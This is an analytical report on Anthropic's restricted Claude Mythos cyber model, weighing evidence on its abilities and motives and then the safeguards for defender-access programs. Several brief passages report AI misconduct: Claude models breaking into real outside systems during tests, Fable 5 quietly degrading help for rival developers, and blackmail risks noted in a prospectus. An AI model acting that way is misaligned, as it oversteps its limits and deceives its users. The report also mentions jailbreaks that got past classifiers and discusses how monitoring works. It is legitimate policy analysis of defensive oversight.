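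In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. The new version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had completed it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic gave this version to its partners.

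Mythos had two versions, which confused the early debate. The research group Epoch AI found that some people who thought Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had relied on tests of the weaker version. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead.

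Anthropic's own test with Firefox supports the same conclusion. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier (2026) with David Lie, reports that Mythos turned a set of flaws into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous flagship model managed two. The charge of exaggeration is therefore wrong about building exploits. Even David Sacks, the Trump adviser who has criticised Anthropic most persistently, said in June that there was "some truth" in its warnings, AsiaOne reported.

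### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

The sceptics have a much better case on finding flaws. Mozilla made 271 fixes in Firefox 150, far more than the 22 that came from scanning an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* judged Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, though the model had found nothing that an elite human couldn't have found. But the scans were part of a working project, not a controlled comparison. Mozilla gave no figures for the computing or staff time each scan used, and its team had presumably learned from the first one.

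The same problem affects the figures for other companies. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 large organisations, and the count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a particularly hard test for Mythos because its developers had already checked the code with several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mythos may be no better than those tools, or curl may have had few flaws left to find.

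Fort made a more direct comparison in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He tested small, cheap open models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and they reproduced much of Mythos's analysis. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing system. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* explains that the small models also had a lot of help, including instructions on which code to examine and a description of the flaw to look for.

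Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, tested how much such help matters. When its researchers gave several models the whole file containing one of the flaws, none found it. Given only the flawed function (a short, self-contained piece of code), the models came closer, but none identified the flaw reliably. According to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, models succeed reliably only with a precise description of how the flaw works, which is usually what a defender is trying to discover.

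AISLE then built a simple tool that searches a whole codebase without hints. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly detected the flaw Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system, even with a very small model. The tool also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is the best evidence that a defender didn't need Mythos to find serious flaws.

The usefulness of such a tool depends on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten are flawed. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions raises about 500 false alarms. If a maintainer needs half an hour to dismiss each one, they waste 250 hours. With a model that wrongly flags 0.1%, they waste five hours.

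Epoch AI thinks Mythos helps most here. The model judges severity better than its predecessors. It also raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. So Anthropic was right about attacks, but its claim of a leap in finding flaws is still unproven.

### What did the open-source scan show?

Anthropic's scan of open-source software provides some evidence on false alarms. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Another 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

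Of the findings in the larger May sample that proved real, only 69% still counted as high or critical. In the sample Anthropic published at launch, reviewers of 198 findings had agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. The two measures aren't identical, but the May result partly supports Schneier and Lie, who had called the launch examples "a highlight reel".

Anthropic published the worse figures itself, which counts in its favour, but it didn't say how it chose the 1,752. If the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the rest would contain more false alarms. The November dashboard eases this concern, because by then reviewers had confirmed 94% of 6,376 findings across all severity levels.

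Repairs have gone much more slowly. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws and that maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Across all severities, the patched share rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. Slow patching doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities, since a flaw is real whether or not anyone has time to fix it. But Anthropic's headline in May was that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. That count measures how well the search went and is very little evidence of how much safer anyone was.

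### Did Anthropic simply lack computing power?

On the day of the launch, the analyst Ben Pouladian argued in *The Compute Confession* (2026) that the restricted release was "not primarily about safety" and that Anthropic couldn't afford to run the model for everyone.

Mythos was expensive, and the restricted release saved a lot of computing, as we would expect if that were true. Mythos Preview cost about three times as much per token as Mythos 5.2 does now. At that price, $100 million in credits would buy at most 4 trillion input tokens. Platformer reported that staff at Meta alone had used more than 60 trillion tokens on AI tools in a month, so a public release could have needed many times the computing that the partners' credits covered.

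Anthropic was still short of computing power in October, when it published the prospectus for its planned share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and thought it would need more.

Anthropic's safety explanation fits the later restrictions much better than a shortage of hardware does. In June, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to selected partners, although they are the same underlying model and presumably cost about the same to run. A company that was only rationing computing would have had no reason to restrict one of them. Cost may well have influenced the decision in April, however.

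### Other commercial reasons to limit access

Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an essay in a business strategy newsletter, suggests a different commercial motive. Companies that sell direct access to a model risk having rivals copy its abilities cheaply. They can earn more by building the model into their own products, which customers find harder to leave. Stratechery therefore expected Anthropic to restrict direct access and offer tailored products instead, "in the name of safety".

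Anthropic has, to some extent, pushed customers towards its own products. Since August, its Enterprise customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos but not prompt it directly. In October, however, Anthropic let many more organisations, and even individuals, apply to use Mythos directly. A company mainly interested in pushing customers towards its own products would hardly have done that.

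Fable 5's launch in June gave critics a stronger example. Anthropic announced that the model would become less helpful, without telling the user, when someone used it to develop a competing frontier language model. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers who might have weaker safeguards, but the measure would also have protected its lead over competitors. After criticism, Anthropic agreed to pass such requests openly to an older model.

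At the same launch, Anthropic stored Fable requests for 30 days, even those from customers it had promised zero data retention. It said it would not train models on the data. Stratechery predicted that it eventually would, because the data was too valuable to ignore, but Anthropic has since restored zero retention for eligible customers.

### Did Anthropic use alarm to sell?

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it on you and then says "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). The $100 million presumably alludes to the credits that Anthropic gave its partners for free, though partners have to pay once they use them up. OpenAI is Anthropic's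 main rival. It had released its own restricted security model a week earlier and now keeps independent researchers out of its most permissive tier.

Less than a month after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans business customers' code for flaws and suggests fixes. It ran on a public model, so buyers didn't need access to Mythos. We would expect a company selling through alarm to launch a product like this while people were still frightened, but a company that believed its own warning and wanted more people to check their code would do the same.

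The form of Anthropic's help also suited its business. It promised up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million in cash. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they get a partner's engineers used to its product. A program designed only to relieve the shortage of people who check and fix flaws would have spent far more on maintainers and reviewers.

The timing in June looks worse. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. On 1 June it filed confidentially for an IPO, and the next day it expanded Glasswing, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, eighteen days after its statement about safeguards.

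Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive, who told the magazine that the company was "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Amazon's researchers got past some of those safeguards within days, though Anthropic said weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the work in May, but it was also about to ask investors for money, and a public product would have made that easier.

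Other evidence fits the sales theory less well. The publicity began by accident in March, when a badly configured website revealed the model's existence. And if Anthropic had meant the alarm mainly for investors, its prospectus should have stressed the dangers. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thought it played them down and made Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. The Register, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), emphasised the prospectus's warnings that Anthropic's models might blackmail people or create "existential risks". But American companies have to disclose serious risks before selling shares, so those warnings are weak evidence of a marketing strategy.

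It is also hard to tell whether the alarm worked as marketing, because nobody has separated the effect of Mythos on revenue from other causes. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $17 billion in the third quarter alone. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, attributed the growth partly to demand for coding tools. By his figures, annualized revenue had already grown about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May. The credits were worth only 0.6% of first-half revenue, so they would have been cheap advertising even if they brought in little business.

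### Did Anthropic want to shape regulation?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks uses "regulatory capture" to mean persuading the government to adopt strict rules that Anthropic can easily meet and its competitors can't.

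Regulation can favour large AI developers because a fixed compliance cost takes a smaller share of their revenue. If a new rule cost every developer $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would have to spend half of it on compliance. Anthropic took in $10 million every 80 minutes in the third quarter.

Sacks repeated the accusation in March, saying Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington" for AI models and chips, according to *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic’s Regulatory Plot* (2026) by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group. Both remarks came before Glasswing, so the dispute over Anthropic's policies did not start with Mythos. The program could still have given the company a new argument for those policies. In June, Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos".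 This is Sacks's paraphrase of Amodei, but Anthropic says it briefed senior officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before the launch.

In August the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it supports exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. Sacks replied by warning against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval. Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, noting that San Francisco has thousands of restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he accepted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

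The exemptions are a good answer for most start-ups, if lawmakers keep them, but a weaker one for companies about to outgrow them and for makers of powerful open models, which were part of Sacks's complaint. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models while dealing with their particular risks. Whether the rules do that depends on details such as what a developer must prove before publishing an open model, which nobody can withdraw afterwards.

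American companies have to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which bills their lobbyists work on. These records could show whether Anthropic lobbied harder for model testing after April, but not that it started Glasswing for that purpose.

Anthropic's warnings influenced the government. AsiaOne reported that officials grew more concerned after hearing them, and in June Trump ordered a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release. But the harshest measure that month was the directive that forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. Stratechery noted that cynics would ask why Anthropic fought the government for "doing exactly what you claim to want". A company seeking favourable rules would not have chosen the shutdown, though Anthropic could have sought such rules and lost control of the result.

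The prospectus supports either reading. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but says that slowing AI development has to involve the whole industry. Someone who sincerely feared a dangerous race would say that, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind, but so would someone who wanted competitors to face the same limits.

### Have rivals caught up with Mythos?

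Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI probably had one earlier than that. In August it rated its unreleased Astra model a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety rules, and it released GPT-6 Astra the following month. But the forecast was about many companies, so it is too soon to say whether it was right.

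The best open models are now four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks.

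If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November. The institute warned against assuming this because Mythos was an unusually large jump. It is unclear whether any open model has matched it since. Attackers may not need an open model that strong if they can afford many attempts with a weaker one. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, provided that failed attempts didn't alert anyone.

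The forecast that competitors would soon have something similar weakens the claim that Anthropic was selling Mythos as unique. But it also gave customers a reason to buy protection quickly.

### What would outsiders need to know?

Mixed motives don't settle whether a defender program helps. A patch fixes a vulnerability whether the company that paid to find it wanted safety, sales or both. According to Stratechery, Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, and it is "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that they also suit its business. If that is right, a hospital would learn very little about whether its software is safer from proof that Anthropic is sincere.

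Motives are more useful for predicting what a company will do when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic's record is mixed. It published a low patch count that made Glasswing look weak, but it released Fable 5 suspiciously soon after saying that nobody could yet release such a model safely. OpenAI mocked Anthropic's caution in April but delayed its own Astra model in August.

Both companies now publish entry rules, but outsiders could judge the programs better if the companies also published how many applicants of each kind they accept and refuse. If large customers got in far more often than hospitals or maintainers with equally important software, commercial interest would be a likely reason. The companies could also report how many members became paying customers after their credits ran out.

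Better tests would show how much the restricted model adds. An independent tester could give Mythos and a cheap public model the same code, time and budget, and include some code with no known flaws to reveal false alarms. Schneier and Lie would want such tests to cover more than popular software. They argue that models do best on the kinds of code they were trained on, and are probably weakest on code for systems such as medical devices and industrial controls. They also want governments to fund access for academics and require companies to publish overall performance figures. Each additional researcher with access adds some risk of a leak, which is a reason to limit how many get the model itself.

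Patch counts carry much less risk. Anthropic's dashboard covers open-source software, but a similar one for partners' own products would show how many flaws they repaired, how serious those flaws were and how long the patches took. Anthropic has promised more detail about partners' findings once most users have installed the fixes. It could publish totals sooner, because a count of repaired flaws doesn't reveal where the others are.

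## Which safeguards reduce leakage and misuse, and at what cost?

The controls that keep the model and its findings away from attackers start before a defender's first request and continue after the model has answered. Most of them work well against an outsider with a stolen login but poorly against an approved user whose job already involves writing exploits. Monitoring is probably the most useful control, but it also creates a new collection of secrets that attackers could steal.

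### Checks before the first request

An identity check ties an account to a person or company that the developer could name to the police. This discourages anonymous misuse and makes bans harder to evade, because a banned user can't simply return with a new email address. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation must first pass a check by Persona, a company that verifies businesses, and OpenAI then reviews whether it is suitable. Identity checks miss people like Peter Williams, who did not lie about who he was. They also take up applicants' time and require them to give personal documents to one more company.

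The developer also sets conditions for how members protect their access. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks an organisation to attest that its staff need more than a password to sign in and that it replaces its API keys, the long passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. Red Team Access requires background checks, controlled devices and limits on where the customer's network can send data. Anthropic's software can enforce the rule on keys, but Anthropic mostly has to rely on what the customer reports about background checks.

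Companies can't pass their access on to outside testers, so the testing firm has to apply for its own. A firm that wants to use the model for its clients also has to name a company officer who signs off on the service. But these customer rules don't cover Anthropic's own contractors, and in April 2026 outsiders reached Mythos Preview through one of them. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the conditions it sets for its suppliers. Holding them to the Red Team standard would be an obvious start, and Anthropic would bear the cost.

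### Named people, short-lived keys and known devices

OpenAI's program approves specific user accounts and keys, under an addendum included in the Romanian version of its application form, *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with those accounts and keys, and can't share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent. Anthropic restricts its two higher tiers to members of the team the applicant named. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit, so colleagues have a reason to object when someone hands out seats carelessly.

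Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. If a thief copies a seven-day key at a random moment, it will work for another three and a half days on average. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview still had access after two weeks. But expiry does little against a thief who can also copy the replacement key. Anthropic already disallows API keys in the higher tiers and will do the same in Defense Access from 15 December. It recommends that programs use temporary passes instead.

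By default, GPT-6 Cyber's API also accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. A stolen login won't work from any other address, though an intruder already inside the customer's network could still use it.

All these controls reduce access leaks and resale. They do little about insiders, who have their own logins, and they make it easier for honest people to lock themselves out. An individual Daybreak member who has to use a recovery key waits at least 48 hours to get back in, according to OpenAI, and one who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. A volunteer is less likely than a bank to have spare sign-in keys, and so might lose access for two days during an attack.

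### Limits on targets

Both companies tell members to test only systems they own or have permission to test, but approval doesn't enforce this. OpenAI warns that Trusted Access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". It advises customers who let the model act on its own to check each proposed action against the approved scope, and to refuse risky actions whenever that check is unavailable. It also advises them to set separate limits on which files and networks the model can reach, and to keep records.

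This is good advice, because a written instruction is a weak barrier. Claude models broke into real outside systems during safety tests after a misconfigured environment connected them to the internet. A working network boundary would have stopped them, however they interpreted their task. But the customer has to build and maintain these limits, and a small team may not have anyone who can.

A developer could take on more of this work by making customers prove that they control a system before the model attacks it. Website owners already do this to get security certificates, often by placing a specified file on their site. This would reduce attacks on strangers' live systems, but it wouldn't stop someone from developing an exploit on their own machine, against a copy of widely used software, and then selling it.

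Anthropic now also accepts applications for "constrained products", in which a security firm's customers benefit from the model but can't direct it or see its raw output. These products are safer than direct access but less useful to a defender with an unusual problem.

### Blocking requests and watching for patterns

Both developers run classifiers, separate software that checks for dangerous requests and answers and can block them, even for members of defender programs. Anthropic told a new member in a September email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it would stop blocking common security work by default, but only for the uses described in the application. The member could report mistaken blocks for review.

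The best evidence for blocking comes from tests of the public model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful cyber requests when one outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on it. Each test was a single request, though, and Amazon's researchers got past some of the safeguards within days of the release. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak in the later Fable 5.1.

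The classifiers hinder defenders when they block legitimate work. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes correct blocks. That average could hide a heavy burden on security staff. If the safeguards intervened in 4% of all sessions, and security work made up 10% of sessions but accounted for every intervention, 40% of security sessions would be affected. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that it would block some harmless work, though it also reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

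A classifier that judges each request separately can miss someone who keeps trying. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. If the developer looks at the attempts together and closes the account after 20, the chance is about 10%. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives repeated attempts like these as a reason for storing conversations for 30 days. Stored records can also show that someone has started using a stolen login, or that several accounts are being used for the same attack.

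WhatsApp's discovery of Pegasus on its servers shows that a service provider can catch attackers through monitoring. There is less public evidence from AI defender programs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", including the use of stolen business logins, but gives no figures. Monitoring would miss a sale like Williams's, because it happens outside the monitored service.

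### How monitoring exposes defenders

The records that reveal misuse also reveal what defenders have found:

1. A bank gives the model its code and asks for flaws.
2. The model replies with the location of a flaw and perhaps an exploit that proves it.
3. The developer stores the request and the reply so that its systems can look for misuse.
4. Until the bank repairs the flaw, the stored copy is about as useful to an attacker as the bank's own report.
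5. The developer stores such copies for many banks, utilities and software makers, so a single break-in could expose all of them.

Glasswing partners found 129,000 flaws between April and July. If they found them at an even pace, a 30-day store would contain details of more than 30,000. That is about seven times the number of open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November without knowing of a patch. Owners would already have repaired some of the 30,000, but a thief would still get a very large number of findings from one place.

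Confidential records can be at risk even when nobody steals them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that several AI providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have had leaks that exposed confidential chats to search engines. It also describes a case in which a judge made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. Providers can therefore keep a promise to delete records only if the law allows it.

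By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems have flagged, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Those systems are meant to flag conversations about working exploits, so some of defenders' most sensitive records may be kept the longest.

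### Can developers monitor defenders without reading their secrets?

Keeping records for less time would help a little. Suppose a company finds ten flaws a day and takes 60 days to repair each one. It has 600 unrepaired flaws at any time, of which 30 days of records cover 300 and seven days would cover 70. But with only seven days of records, the developer would miss any pattern that takes more than a week to appear. Even 30 days is much shorter than the three years over which Williams sold his employer's tools.

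Both companies are instead giving customers control of the records. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches, but two weeks later Anthropic announced a system similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search them for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which also searches records that the customer controls. API projects that use a Daybreak model with zero data retention generally need Private Safety Processing.

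The designs differ in who receives alerts. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but not the conversation that triggered it, and can decide whether to act. A customer that disagrees can choose to share the conversation. Anthropic's system sends alerts directly to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. Customers asked for this, but it would fail if the thief were the person receiving the alerts, as could have happened with Williams at Trenchant.

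Alerts should go to at least two people who don't report to each other. The developer could also keep a digital fingerprint of each record, which would show if someone later altered or deleted the record but wouldn't reveal its contents.

The extra privacy costs customers money. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but the customer's cloud provider bills for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to staff the alert queue. If a company runs 20,000 sessions a day, the system flags one in a thousand, and each alert takes half an hour to check, the queue requires ten hours of work a day. A large bank can afford this, but a hospital probably can't. Volunteers on ordinary paid plans can't choose the extra privacy, because Anthropic already stores their conversations.

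Customer-held keys also protect only the stored copy. The model has to process a request unencrypted to answer it, so the developer's servers still briefly handle the secret. Engineers are trying to close this gap with confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip that the machine's operator can't read. They combine it with remote attestation, which lets the chip prove which software it is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for this work, lists remaining problems, including how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates.

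Outsiders also need a way to check the promises. When OpenAI previewed its system, nobody outside the company could confirm that the system found patterns without staff reading the content, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* observed. An independent auditor could plant harmless test cases to see whether the monitoring catches them, and check the log of who opened which records. Neither task requires reading real conversations, so the auditor wouldn't become one more person able to leak them.

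### Marked copies, less detail and later delivery

Reports of flaws need different protection once they leave the developer, because nobody can monitor what a recipient does with an email. The sender can give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. Eight details with two possible versions each give 2^8, or 256, combinations, enough for each of 200 partners to have its own. The packet in the 2012 MAPP leak accidentally marked the code, but it showed only which chain of people had handled it. A separate mark for each member could have shown whose copy leaked.

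Marking each recipient's copy deters careless or greedy recipients but not a spy agency, because the marks help only if the leaked copy surfaces with enough of the original intact. A match shows only whose copy leaked, so an honest partner may be blamed for a copy that an intruder stole. The sender also has to prepare the marked copies.

A sender can also give riskier recipients less information, as Microsoft did when it stopped sending proofs of concept to some MAPP members. This probably delays attackers less than it used to, because an attacker with a capable model might be able to write the missing code from a precise description. The measure also disadvantages the restricted security vendors' customers, because the vendors have less to work with when preparing protection.

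Sharing details closer to release works regardless of what attackers can do with a description. Vendors who only need to recognise attacks could be told a day or two before release, though some may not finish preparing in time. Nobody has measured how many leaks this prevents.

### Revoking access

Revocation can stop an access leak or continuing misuse once someone notices it, but it can't recover anything already taken. OpenAI may suspend a member without a refund at its sole discretion, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Some revocation is automatic. For example, an individual Daybreak member can lose approval by removing the required hardware key from their account.

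Because revocation is so easy, developers can also revoke access by mistake, as OpenAI did with some Daybreak Blue members. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that the repeat check had come back as ineligible and that support staff said they could not change the result. Another user reported the same problem. A few complaints don't show how common this is, but the user was left without access because of the developer's error.

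A developer could reduce the harm from suspensions by matching its response to the danger. Evidence that someone is attacking a stranger's system justifies immediate suspension, but for a lapsed subscription or a failed document check, the developer could usually give the member a few days' warning. A thief using the account would also get those days, so the developer should first check for unusual activity.

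### What contracts add

Contracts mostly help after a breach. Confidentiality terms forbid a recipient from sharing what it learns, and a clear breach gives the other party grounds to act. According to Wee in *MAPP Update*, Microsoft expelled DPTech in 2012 and strengthened its own controls starting with the May release. The expulsion stopped further notices from reaching the firm but couldn't undo the leak.

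Strict confidentiality can also slow repairs, because a partner that finds a flaw in someone else's component can't get it fixed without telling its maintainers. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Computing UK, reports that Glasswing's original terms stopped partners from sharing the flaws they found with anyone outside the program. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May to let partners tell outside security teams, open-source maintainers and the public.

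OpenAI's addendum requires customers to report suspected unauthorised use immediately, which could shorten an access leak if they notice it. It does not let OpenAI inspect a customer's systems, but OpenAI can demand more documents or assurances as a condition of continued access. Including inspections would strengthen audit rights, but defenders would then have to show a supplier how their defences work.

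The addendum also makes customers pay for claims by third parties harmed by a violation, and removes the usual cap on customers' liability. Liability deters a company only if it thinks it could be caught and can afford to pay. Suppose a dishonest firm could earn $1 million by selling access and has a 10% chance of being caught. The penalty has to exceed $10 million to make the sale unprofitable on average, but a firm with $2 million in assets can't lose more than $2 million. An honest bank with billions in assets, however, has good reason to worry about one bad employee. Governments that can't legally accept the liability clause are exempt from it, although a government could do some of the worst damage.

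OpenAI's extra terms for government users prohibit offensive operations and stealing data. Paragon's contract with Italy also set limits, but they had little effect because Paragon couldn't see what its customer was doing. OpenAI's terms will be more effective only if its monitoring covers government users.

### When the law overrides a contract

If a government orders a company to hand over a flaw report, the company has to break either its contract or the law. Most companies will obey the government, because defying it may lose them their licence to operate and could send their staff to prison, whereas breaking the contract may lose them money and a partnership.

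A contract can require the company to warn its partner about such an order, but the order may forbid that too. An audit might not help either, because employees legally bound to keep the order secret can't tell the auditor about it. A penalty might give the company another reason to keep quiet.

The more reliable protection is to limit what the company has when the order arrives. The developer can refuse to admit the company, send it less detail, or send the detail later. Hosting the model also helps, because a state that takes over a member's account still has to send its requests through the developer's servers, though the state could still obtain any flaws the member has already found.

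Defenders outside the United States have the same worry about American developers, because a court or agency could order Anthropic or OpenAI to produce stored conversations whatever the companies have promised. Customer-held storage is the best option available to a foreign agency, but it would also need to keep the records and keys out of American companies' reach.

### Making selection fairer

Most of these safeguards favour large organisations, which already have background checks, spare keys and staff to read alerts. A developer can offset some of this advantage without lowering its security standards.

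Publishing the criteria for access is the simplest safeguard. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from each type of applicant, so a small testing firm can see what it lacks before applying, and outsiders can question the requirements. The linux-distros mailing list admits members under public rules about past conduct, and its members include volunteer projects as well as Microsoft. A developer can publish its standards and still keep its fraud checks secret.

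Appeals would correct individual mistakes. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic had approved him instantly, while OpenAI's system rejected him several times even though Persona accepted his documents. A teammate was approved after trying different devices. OpenAI's support staff replied that the process did not support retries or appeals at the time. The researcher may have been wrong about the cause, but applicants shouldn't have to change devices to find out why they were rejected. A useful appeal would go to a different reviewer, who would answer by a set date and give at least a general reason.

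Reserving review slots would help where a shortage of reviewers causes delays. A team that can assess 50 applications a week could reserve ten slots for hospitals, utilities and open-source projects, and apply the same tests to them as to everyone else. Ten other applicants would wait longer. Neither company's published rules appear to include reserved slots. Anthropic does give applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it considers the higher one, which makes delays less harmful.

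An end date on exclusive access would keep the early partners' head start from becoming permanent. The developer could promise that chosen partners will have a model to themselves for no more than, say, 90 days, after which any defender who meets the published conditions may apply. Glasswing, which had no deadline, took six months to reach that point. The deadline would not force the developer to release the model to the public before its safeguards were ready. The linux-distros list limits embargoes to 14 days, which suggests that a fixed date can work when everyone knows it in advance. However, early partners would lose part of their advantage, and the developer would have to hire enough people to review applications.

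In this table, "evidence" means that a measure helped in a real case or a test. The other column covers losses that the measure should reduce, though nobody has shown that it does.

| Measure | Evidence that it reduces | Only reasoning that it reduces | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and organisation checks | None found | Resold access, misuse by strangers | Applicants, especially those refused by mistake |
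| Security conditions for members and suppliers | None found | Access leaks | Members, especially small ones |
| Named users, short-lived keys, known devices | None found | Access leaks | Members |
| Limits on targets | None found | Misuse against outside systems | Members that build the limits |
| Automatic blocking | Misuse, in tests of Fable 5 | Harm from access leaks | Defenders whose work it blocks |
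| Monitoring for patterns | Misuse, in WhatsApp's detection of Pegasus | Access leaks, some insider theft | Defenders, in privacy and staff time |
| Short retention, customer-held records | None found | Findings leaks from the developer | Customers |
| Marked copies | Findings leaks: an accidental mark helped trace one in 2012 | Insider theft of reports | Senders |
| Less detail, later delivery | None found | Findings leaks | Recipients and their customers |
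| Revocation | Continuing misuse: NSO disconnected customers after abuse | Access leaks | Members cut off by mistake |
| Contracts | Repeat findings leaks: Microsoft expelled DPTech | Insider theft, misuse | Members with assets to lose |
| Published criteria | Favouritism, on the linux-distros list | Favouritism in AI programs | Developers |
| Appeals and reserved places | None found | Favouritism | Developers, and applicants who wait longer |
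| End date for exclusivity | None found for AI models | Favouritism | Early partners and developers |
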